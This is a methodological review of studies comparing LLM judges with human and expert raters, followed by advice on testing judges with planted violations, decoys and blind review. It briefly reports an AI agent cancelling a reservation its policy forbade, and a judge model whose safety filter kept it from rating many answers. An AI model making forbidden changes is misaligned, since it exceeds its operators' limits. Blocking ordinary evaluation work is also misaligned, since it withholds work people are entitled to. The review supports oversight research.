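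Judges can agree with people equally well on clear cases but differ from each other on borderline ones. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions to four chatbots to test whether their answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, labeled the answers as aligned with the declaration, partially aligned or misaligned. Each then relabeled 135 of the other's answers, and their labels matched 82% of the time. Their agreement was 0.80 on a version of kappa that penalizes disagreements between neighboring labels less.

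The two annotators had also written the questions together, so their standards were probably more alike than those of two outsiders would be. Some of their labels are debatable. For example, they labeled three chatbots' answers misaligned for agreeing that police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily based on crime statistics.

Four models then judged whether each answer was aligned or misaligned. Raad and colleagues left the partially aligned answers out of the main test, so the judges had an easier task than the annotators. They used 711 of those answers to measure how strict each judge was. The percentages here are calculated from their published counts and scores.

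| Judge | Matches the human label on clear answers | Misaligned answers caught | Borderline answers called misaligned | Borderline answers called misaligned, with four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 90% | 62% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 82% | 55% | 53% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 79% | 47% | 41% |
| Fanar | 85% | 26% | 9% | 24% |

The top three judges differ little in the first column, but GPT-4o-mini called 62% of borderline answers misaligned and Grok called 47%. Neither is wrong, because the annotators had put these answers in the middle category for containing both aligned and misaligned elements. Most of the answers that Fanar, a Qatari model, judged were aligned, so it matched the human label 85% of the time despite missing about three quarters of the misaligned ones. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging many answers, so it was tested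 on fewer than the other judges.

Adding examples to the prompt left the four judges in the same order of leniency, but it more than doubled the share of borderline answers that Fanar marked as misaligned. Raad and colleagues conclude from the stable order that leniency is a property of the model and not of the prompt. That goes a little too far, given the change in Fanar's results and the small number of prompts they tried.

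Judges that differ in strictness can still rank chatbots similarly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, GPT-5.4 reported violation rates 2 to 13 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 did for every chatbot, but the two judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.975.

### Questions that divide experts

A judge that can only answer yes or no cannot indicate that a case is contested. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave their judges a third option. Three annotators with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it relied on the text of a law or on its purpose. They could choose either of two opposing views or "unknown/hard to say". Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, and kappa for all three was 0.47.

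Ten models from 2026 answered the same questions. They agreed with an individual annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, both on the five questions where annotators agreed most and on the two where they agreed least. On the five, annotators agreed with each other 76–81% of the time, and the models agreed with an annotator 75–79% of the time. On whether an opinion favored equal treatment or more equal outcomes, annotators agreed with each other 51% of the time and the models agreed with them 48% of the time. On whether it leaned conservative or liberal, the rates were 53% and 54%.

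Every model also chose "hard to say" more often when one annotator disagreed with the other two than when all three agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models are unsure about the same questions as people. But part of this pattern follows from the design. There were only three options, so when all three annotators gave different answers, one must have chosen "hard to say". The models may have responded to whatever made that person unsure, such as an opinion that barely touches on the question, rather than predicting how much people would disagree.

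Even so, a judge's "hard to say" could be useful, much like the "maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues recommend for human raters. The shop could send those replies to a person, though it would still miss some disagreements. For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "hard to say" and the annotator chose a side. When the other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, differed from an annotator, they most often chose the opposite side.

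### Clinical judgment

Professional criteria are often broad because professionals know from experience how to apply them. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years of experience score about 3,000 answers to 524 questions from community health workers. Other clinicians had written some of the answers, and AI models the rest. Two of the practitioners independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including logical reasoning, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. They then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

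The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, and no other judge matched them on more than three. Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into juries. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, even though the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these same clinicians' average scores.

"Matched" here means only that the judge's expected score on a criterion was very likely to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. A judge could meet this standard by scoring some answers too high and others too low. Claude may have done this by rewarding longer answers too much. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 2.57 with Claude, compared with 1.20 with the clinicians.

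Agreement on individual answers was low in all pairings. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between judges and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between judges. The clinicians' figure is based on scores given after discussion, so their independent scores presumably agreed even less. The size of the discussions' effect is unknown because nobody recorded the original scores.

The judges failed most clearly to match the clinicians on potential for demographic bias. Nearly all of the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians marked some answers down. General ignorance of Rwanda does not fully explain this, because the judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of local context. The clinicians may have recognized assumptions about patients that the models missed, or they may have been too quick to see bias. Nobody planted biased statements in the answers,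 so there are no known cases of bias to check either group's scores against.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between tasks. It compared six open-weight models with panels of clinical experts on four sets of German hospital documents. For scored criteria, it measured the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' median. The judges' succinctness scores were off by 1.05–1.40 points for summaries of clinical reports, but by only 0.31–0.65 points for summaries of nursing notes, where all the judges met the researchers' human benchmark. A judge that scores succinctness well on one kind of document may therefore score it poorly on another.

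Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges diverged most from the experts on the scored items where the experts agreed most. This is largely because they measured divergence by comparing a judge's score with the full spread of the experts' scores. A judge that gives a 3 has no overlap with experts who all give a 4, but it does overlap with experts whose scores are spread from 2 to 5. When the researchers used distance from the experts' median instead, the judges came slightly closer to the experts as the experts' agreement increased.

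In another task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge that caught the most had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, at 0.52 compared with a median of 0.84.

Comparing two whole documents was the hardest task for the judges. They read two summaries of the same hospital stay, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better one on each criterion. Their overall chance-corrected agreement with the experts was only 0.20–0.50, and they reversed 17–34% of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. When the experts were split, the judges rarely used the option to call a tie.

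Pakull and colleagues interpret the reversals as a preference for summaries written by models. When a judge changed its choice after a swap, it usually changed to the model's summary. But a judge that favored whichever summary came first could produce the same pattern, because moving the human summary to second place puts the model's summary first. The judges' accuracy fell when the human summary came second, which fits this simpler explanation. Either way, a single comparison in one order would be a poor basis for choosing between documents.

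### Research taste

Experts can disagree so much about which research ideas are good that it is hard even to build a test of LLM judges. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton described an attempt to build one for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

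Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed with those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but it was 68% among revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

This tests discussion better than SummEval's second round of expert ratings does, because it compares each pair with two researchers who took no part in their discussion. If discussion had only made a pair agree with each other, their agreement with the other pair would not have increased. The rise among confident judgments suggests that some discussions corrected mistakes, such as a misread proposal, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

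Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for the final benchmark. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time. Both people and models were measured against the confident researcher's preference, which makes the comparison fairer than many in earlier studies, but it covers only the more clear-cut choices. Anthropic, where two of the team's three members worked, explains that the team looked for cases where people agree because disagreement would make the right answer unclear.

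The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others, including the newer Claude Opus 5, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of research taste, because if 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which is harder to attribute to luck, although all these scores come from the same 92 pairs.

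One mistake the models made was to focus on how well each proposal answered its prompt, such as a question about how to anticipate new attacks, even though the rubric they were given said not to. They did this especially when both proposals answered the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so each model made about three more correct choices.

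A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the discussion site LessWrong objected that the test gave neither side a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a reasonable objection to treating 77% as a limit on human judgment. With a day to read the related literature, the researchers might agree more or find better reasons to disagree. The objection explains less of the gap between people and models, since the people also worked quickly.

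### What predicts agreement

Comparing individual criteria may reveal a pattern. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* adds three criteria, on which an LLM judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident each made the same 640 ratings of answers to questions about eye health. The table shows kappas from this study and two of the earlier ones, starting with the criteria on which the judge did best relative to people. The judge for *EUDAIMONIA* is Opus 4.6.

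| Criterion | Study | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has authority on the question | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Expressing emotions | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Empathy | *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | 0.65 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Accuracy | *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | 0.66 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Inventing a personal life | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.90 | 0.95 |
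| Explicit apology | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Completeness | *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | 0.57 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Deferring to the user | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Hooks to prolong the conversation | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Flattery | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Neither how subjective a criterion seems nor how closely people agree on it explains this order. The judge agreed with the two doctors more on empathy than on completeness, though empathy seems more subjective. People agreed closely with each other about flattery and hooks, but the judge agreed with them much less.

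Judges did well mostly on criteria that concern something visible in the response, such as an apology or a chatbot's claim to have a sister. The last four criteria require a rater to compare the response with something that isn't in it. Flattery depends on how much praise the user deserved, and completeness on what a full answer would include. The radiology judges' trouble with omissions and the cultural judges' trouble with missing context fit this pattern too.

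There are exceptions, though. The judge did well on accuracy, which also depends on facts outside the response, perhaps because models have extensive medical knowledge. Opus 4.6 did worse than people (0.75 against 0.90) at detecting when a chatbot implied that it was human by saying "we", even though the word is plainly visible in the response. Each row from *EUDAIMONIA* also includes only 20 responses. Still, *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, likewise concludes that judges can approximate clinicians' ratings when a task concerns observable properties and has an explicit rubric.

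Specific criteria seem to help most when they are written for each item. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, a criterion might require the answer to one question to give a drug and its dosage. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria OpenAI tested, compared with four out of 11 for the best judge in Rwanda. The two studies differ in other ways, such as yes/no labels instead of five-point scores, so the criteria may not account for the whole gap. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4-Turbo in which rubrics written for each item worked better than general ones. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with physicians when both sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four explicit categories.

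Item-specific criteria mostly move the ambiguity to an earlier step, when someone chooses the criteria. Anyone can check whether an answer gives a dosage, but a clinician has to decide whether a good answer needs one. Two clinicians might write different criteria for the same question, and the judge could apply both lists almost perfectly. Its agreement with the clinicians would show that it can apply their criteria, but not that it could have written them.

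More detailed general instructions have helped less. When Raad and colleagues added human-rights principles such as dignity and non-discrimination to the prompt, agreement on clear answers rose by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok. In the German hospital study, adding rules to the prompt made some judges worse at scoring thoroughness.

Judges may also agree with people more when both see the same material. The legal annotators read the majority and dissenting opinions of a case together, and every model agreed with them more when it did the same than when it read the opinions separately. Williams and colleagues suggest that giving judges Rwandan clinical guidelines might similarly bring them closer to the local clinicians, but they didn't test this. Extra context can also distract a judge, as with the prompts in *TASTE*.

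The effect of the people's expertise on agreement is less clear. Agreement was high in *EUDAIMONIA* and *UDHRBench*, where the annotators had written the criteria or worked with those who did. It was lower where clinicians and safety researchers relied on their own professional judgment, but their criteria were also broader, so either difference or both could explain the lower agreement. In the eye-health study, the judge agreed slightly more with the senior ophthalmologist than with the resident on accuracy and empathy, and slightly less on completeness.

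Stronger models don't reliably agree with people more than weaker ones do. In Rwanda, MedGemma, a smaller model specialized in medicine, matched the clinicians on three criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on one. The German study compared two versions of the same Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before it answers. When both were given the same added rules, the reasoning version did worse. Its scores for report summaries differed from the experts' by 1.30 points on average, compared with 1.02 for the other version, and it caught 62% of the harmful errors in patients' letters, compared with 90%.

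## How to test whether a judge detects planted patterns or follows human consensus

If someone inserts "Try reading more slowly" into a reply, three kinds of judge will flag it: one that recognizes condescension, one that recognizes planted remarks, and one that copies people's verdicts. Telling them apart requires items on which they would differ, such as a condescending reply that nobody altered, a harmless sentence that resembles a put-down, and an insult that most readers overlook.

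A study built from such items could have these parts:

| Part of the study | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Planted remarks ranging from blatant to subtle | The judge catches only insults that nobody could miss |
| Several planters, both people and models | The judge shares one planter's idea of condescension or recognizes that planter's style |
| Natural violations that experts agree on | The judge's skill is limited to planted remarks |
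| Decoys, which look like violations but break nothing | The judge reacts to certain words or to signs of editing |
| Clean replies that people have checked | The judge's apparent false alarms are real violations |
| Blind expert review of flags that only the judge or only the people raised | One side loses marks for the other side's mistakes |
| A second look by the experts, with the planted remark pointed out | Either that people overlooked the remark or that they hold a different standard |

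### An example with two judges

Suppose the shop collects 50 replies of each kind and tests two judges on them. These figures are invented:

| Kind of reply | Correct verdict | Judge A flags | Judge B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted violation | Violation | 48 | 42 |
| Natural violation | Violation | 20 | 40 |
| Decoy | No violation | 30 | 8 |
| Clean | No violation | 5 | 5 |

The usual test has only planted and clean replies. Judge A is right on 93 of those 100 replies (48 + 45) and judge B on 87 (42 + 45), so the team would choose A. On the 100 natural violations and decoys, A is right on 40 (20 + 20) and B on 82 (40 + 42). The usual test therefore leads the team to choose the judge that misses more of the natural violations found in the shop's everyday mail.

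Judge A flags 60% of the decoys but only 40% of the natural violations. It must be responding to something that decoys share with planted remarks and many natural violations lack, such as the phrase "as I explained".

Fifty replies of each kind are enough to establish B's advantage but not A's. Both judges read the same replies, so the team should count the replies that only one judge gets right. A's lead of 6 on planted remarks could mean that only A catches 6 of them (p ≈ 0.03), or that only A catches 8 and only B catches 2 (p ≈ 0.11). B's lead of 20 on natural violations is significant no matter how many violations both judges catch (p ≈ 0.002 at most).

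### Planted and natural violations

The team should grade the planted remarks for subtlety without using the judges it is testing. It could show the replies to readers outside the panel and record how many notice each remark. A judge that detects condescension will probably do worse on the subtler remarks, as people do. A judge that does equally well on all of them may be very good at detecting condescension, or it may be detecting signs of editing that don't depend on how insulting the remark is.

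A set of planted remarks can be unrealistic even if each remark is believable. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the models' imitations of faulty student programs for human work and rated the imitations as more plausible than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78 on average). But the models mostly produced clean, textbook-style bugs, while 28% of the real programs fell into a catch-all "other" category. The shop's team should therefore compare the variety of planted remarks with the variety in its own mail.

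One way to get more natural violations is to alter the material a model writes from, rather than its finished answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) altered source passages, for example by changing a 48% rise in a basketball league's attendance to 35%. Three models wrote answers from the altered passages, and judges checked the answers against the originals. The models stated the errors in their own words, so there was no inserted sentence for a judge to spot. However, only about half the answers adopted the false claim, so someone has to check which ones did. The shop could similarly give a model a case note describing the customer as slow, let it write the whole reply, and have people check whether the reply is condescending.

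Planting can also fail without anyone noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which a model was used to write false answers. That step failed, making one judge's accuracy appear to drop by 32 percentage points between languages. The spurious drop persisted when the number of items grew from 50 to 500 and when a different model produced the answers.

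Ballı points out that when a fixed rule is used to change a correct answer, each item can be checked automatically. No fixed rule can make a reply condescending, so people have to read the planted replies to check them. A model is a poor substitute for these readers, because a test that a model has vetted can be easier for models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this with pairs of sentences that test grammar.

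Planting patterns from several sources shows how much a judge's score depends on the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same judge scored 0.94 on false statements the researchers added to clinical notes and 0.83 on errors physicians curated. The shop could set aside the replies from one source while it writes the judge's prompt, and test on them only at the end.

To check whether a judge favors a planter from its own model family, the team should compare it with other judges on the same replies, because a planter that writes easy violations will make every judge look good. Selvam and Ghosh made this kind of comparison to test whether judges overlook errors in answers that their own model wrote. The judge whose model wrote the answers caught 0.5 percentage points fewer planted errors than the other two judges' average on the same answers (95% confidence interval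 from 2.7 points fewer to 1.7 more).

For the natural set, several experts should independently read a random sample of the shop's mail, plus replies that customers complained about. This way, the set isn't limited to violations that one reader noticed. Replies that the experts disagree on should go in a separate set, since they have no agreed answer to score a judge against.

Results on planted and natural items can be similar on one measure and different on another. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gave 13 models sets of company documents that contradicted one another. The models recognized 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the planted ones, a difference that was not significant. But their answers scored 0.83 for faithfulness to the documents on natural conflicts and 0.68 on planted ones. With only 27 natural conflicts, a single model's recognition rate on them has a margin of error of about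 18 percentage points. The similar recognition rates are encouraging but don't establish that the two kinds are equally hard.

The clinical-notes study found a clearer difference between planted omissions and real notes. Under the same flagging rules, the judges' detections and false alarms both rose steeply on the real notes. The system judged an average of 2.0 facts to be missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the planted test. A threshold that works on replies with one planted remark each may therefore need adjusting for ordinary mail.

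### Decoys and matched controls

A decoy should resemble a violation as closely as possible without being one. "As you explained last time, the lamp arrived without a bulb" has nearly the same wording as one of the shop's planted remarks, but it isn't condescending. A judge that flags it is probably reacting to the wording. The planters should also insert harmless sentences, such as "Our warehouse is closed on Sundays," the same way they insert insults. A judge that flags those replies is probably reacting to signs of editing.

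Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used decoys and other matched controls to test whether judges can spot citations of outdated documents. They took 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another, according to the official index. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. From each case they made three answers:

- A fault cites the old document after its replacement appeared.
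- A date control cites the same old document at an earlier date, when it was still correct.
- A current-document control cites the new document.

Each case had a matching decoy, an answer that cites an older document which a newer one has updated but not replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but the abstracts contained no sentence announcing a replacement.

| Judge | Faults caught (of 48) | Date controls flagged (of 48) | Decoys flagged (of 48) |
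|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (pilot) | 42 | 43 | not tested |

Qwen caught more faults than Claude, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. It was objecting to old documents with little regard to the date in the question, and a test using only the faults would not have shown this. Adding two worked examples to its prompt, one of them a correct answer that the judge should pass, cut those false alarms to 5.

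The decoys give weaker evidence about the other judges. Every decoy these judges flagged had a title nearly identical to the newer document's, so the resemblance may have influenced them. Shah and colleagues matched the decoys to the faults on title similarity but not on abstract similarity. Among pairs with near-identical titles, the median abstract similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys. The judges could therefore have told many faults from decoys by how much the abstracts overlapped, without working out which documents were still in force.

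Some of the flagged decoys are also debatable. In one that all four judges in the main test flagged, the newer document describes a new version of the protocol, and a reader could reasonably prefer to cite that document. The index lists the older document as still in force, but that doesn't settle which one better answers the question. Experts should check decoys as carefully as planted violations, especially when the criterion is ambiguous.

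Decoys can also show whether a prompt change makes a judge better at telling faults from non-faults or only makes it flag more. Shah and colleagues gave judges a record of replacements with half the entries missing. Of the 24 faults whose entries were missing, Gemini caught 23 with no record but only 1 with the incomplete record. Warning Gemini that the record was incomplete raised its catches to 22, but also raised the number of decoys it flagged from 0 to 6, the same as with no record. The warning seems to have made Gemini disregard the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

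A judge should be credited with detecting a planted pattern only if it gives the right reason. Claude raised some complaint about 19 of the 48 correct answers that cited the new document, but never complained that the document was out of date. Counting every complaint would have given it a false-alarm rate of 40% instead of zero. The shop should ask its judges to quote the condescending remark, so that a complaint about a wrong delivery date doesn't count as detecting condescension.

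### Reviewing flags that only one side raised

After the judges and the panel have labeled the replies, experts should review those that only a judge or only the panel flagged. The experts should not know who flagged a reply or whether anyone altered it. The team should mix in some replies that both flagged and some that neither did, since experts who see only disputed replies will know to suspect each one.

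*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used a similar procedure for text on which models disagreed. Experts didn't see the models' labels or the label that had led the researchers to select the text. They could choose any label in the guidelines and had to explain their choice. The shop should also hide the judge's explanation, since its style could reveal that a model flagged the text.

Selvam and Ghosh's review shows how misleading the planted label can be. Their judges had to flag any factual error, but the label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim. One adjudicator reviewed 25 flags that counted as false alarms under this label. The judge had found a different, genuine error in 22 cases, the label was wrong in two, and one case was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the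 agency with accounting rules that came from another body.

The adjudicator also reviewed cases where the judge and the label agreed, and confirmed all 31 answers that both had passed and 21 of the 23 that both had faulted. This makes it less likely that the adjudicator simply saw errors everywhere. But a second adjudicator might have applied a looser standard, and even with no false alarms among 25 flags, the true false-alarm rate for such flags could be as high as about 12%. The researchers chose the cases to explain the disagreements, not to estimate how common each kind is.

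Supposedly clean items also need checking. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 587 unaltered runs by medical AI agents that a benchmark's grader had accepted. A rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision. The same grader caught 91% of planted faults overall, but it accepted all 38 runs from which the researchers had removed a laboratory check.

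### A second look at the planted remarks

To find out why experts passed a planted remark, which blind review doesn't show, the team can give them the reply again with the remark highlighted. Experts who now call it condescending had probably overlooked it, while those who still call it harmless hold a different standard from the planter's. The team should also ask whether they noticed the remark the first time, since some will have noticed it and later changed their minds.

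Suppose the experts flagged 30 of the shop's 50 planted remarks on first reading. On the second look they accept 12 of the other 20 as condescending and reject 8. Judge A's 48 flags and judge B's 42 might be distributed like this:

| Experts' response to the planted remark | Remarks | Judge A flags | Judge B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag it on first reading | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Overlook it, then accept it | 12 | 12 | 11 |
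| Reject it both times | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Each judge catches 40 of the 42 remarks the experts consider condescending. A catches 6 more planted remarks than the other judge, but that lead comes entirely from remarks the experts consider harmless. The lead therefore doesn't show that A is better at noticing condescension, and whether it makes A worse depends on whose standard the shop wants.

The 12 overlooked remarks show whether a judge detects condescension or follows human consensus. A judge that copied the experts' first verdicts would flag the first 30 remarks and miss these 12. Judge B flags 11 of them, so it applies something close to the experts' standard and repeats only one of their oversights.

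Some existing disputes lack this kind of evidence. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which models matched the intended labels for grammatical sentences better than people did. According to that study, people's "errors" often reflect real variation in what speakers find acceptable. Asking the same people to look again, with the supposed mistake highlighted, would help show how many of their answers were slips.

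Highlighting a remark may sway the experts. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with chatbots, had annotators revisit only the cases where they had disagreed with an LLM judge, and showed them the judge's label and reasoning. The annotators found many of the judge's labels acceptable, but some may have deferred to its reasoning. The researchers caution that this second review isn't an independent measure of agreement.

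The shop can measure the sway by highlighting harmless sentences too. The experts should see planted remarks, decoys and ordinary sentences in random order, all with the same question: "Is the highlighted sentence condescending?" The question shouldn't mention that anyone inserted it. Suppose the experts had passed 20 decoys on first reading and now call 3 of them condescending, or 15%. If highlighting sways them equally on planted remarks, and $t$ is the number they had really overlooked, then

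$$12 = t + 0.15(20 - t), \qquad t \approx 10.6.$$

About 11 of the 12 acceptances would then reflect real oversights. But if the experts had accepted 11 of the 20 decoys, the same calculation would give only about 2 real oversights, and the second look would provide little evidence of what they had overlooked.

This control may understate the effect, because it is easier to talk someone into objecting to a borderline remark than to a harmless one. Experts may also stand by their first verdict to appear consistent, which would make an oversight look like a different standard. New experts who see only the highlighted version have no earlier verdict to defend. The team could tell half of them that someone inserted the sentence to make the text condescending, and the difference between the two groups' verdicts would show how much that claim sways people.

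A similar control works for judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking answers without the source text found 61% of the errors. Given the wrong source, taken from another item, it found 76%. But its false positives on error-free answers rose by 69%, so it was flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to land on errors. With the right source, it found 92% and produced fewer false positives than with no source. Without the wrong-source control, some of that improvement could have been mistaken for better use of evidence.

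### Consistency is not detection

Matching verdicts from two runs of a judge can be weak evidence that it works, though teams sometimes rely on them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a judge on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent deals with simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them. It agreed on only 56.2% with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database and the required actions.

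Two people labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. In one, it canceled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on whether it saw the policy and the full transcript.

The judge's high pass rate explains its high consistency. Im's counts imply that it passed about 96% of conversations. Two sets of random verdicts with a similar pass rate would agree about 90% of the time, and a judge that passed everything would agree with itself perfectly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar gap in a different task. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, but its correlation with human ratings was 0.16 on writing and 0.03 on mathematics.

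A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it didn't have the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged entirely correct. A judge that failed 73% of conversations at random would catch about 8 of the 11 on average. If Sol had been tested only on forbidden changes, adding the policy would have seemed to fix the problem completely.

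Im also tested a simple rule that checks whether a task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. It caught all 11 cases, but this was guaranteed because the 11 included only cases where a change occurred and the task called for none. The rule also needs part of the benchmark's answer key. It passed 25 other conversations that people had marked wrong, in which an expected change occurred but had the wrong content or timing.

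The study is less informative about whether the agent followed the policy in general, a more ambiguous criterion. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on 65% of conversations at first. After they met to align their criteria and labeled the conversations again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. None of the four main evaluation methods did better than answering "compliant" every time. For this criterion, a second look or a narrower definition would be more useful than another judge.

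### How many replies and shared labels

Comparing a judge with people requires enough items labeled by more than one person. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked its judge on 152 items, but only 30 of them had labels from two people. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405–0.469 between the people and the judge. The researchers inferred that the errors came mainly from ambiguous cases, not from a systematic failure of the judge. But if the labels were split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval around 0.395 would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.72, so people might agree with each other much more, or much less, than they agree with the judge.

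This problem is worse when violations are rare. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically when there are 100 texts and few positive labels. Kappa is similarly sensitive. If two experts each flag 5 of 100 replies, but only 2 of the same ones, kappa is 0.37. If one expert also flags one more of the replies the other flagged, kappa rises to 0.52.

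The shop should therefore have all its experts label the same replies, instead of dividing the replies among them and sharing only a few. If it can't, the test by Omar and colleagues can still help, because it doesn't require the same annotators to label every item, and about 100 items are often enough. But the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, so it can't replace planted remarks and a second look.

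*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human labeling at random, refining the judge's prompt on separate items, and working out the sample size in advance. For example, if a judge catches 80% of planted remarks but only 60% of natural ones, the shop needs about 80 replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the judge catches 70% of natural ones, the shop needs about 290 of each.

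The sample of clean replies may need to be the largest. If 1 in 50 of the shop's everyday replies is condescending, then 1,000 replies contain 20 violations, and judge B would catch about 16 of them. At its false-alarm rate of 5 in 50, it would also flag about 98 of the 980 clean replies. But that rate is based on only 50 replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, and the number of false alarms could be from about 40 to 210. The shop would need a more precise estimate to decide whether its staff have time to read everything the judge flags.
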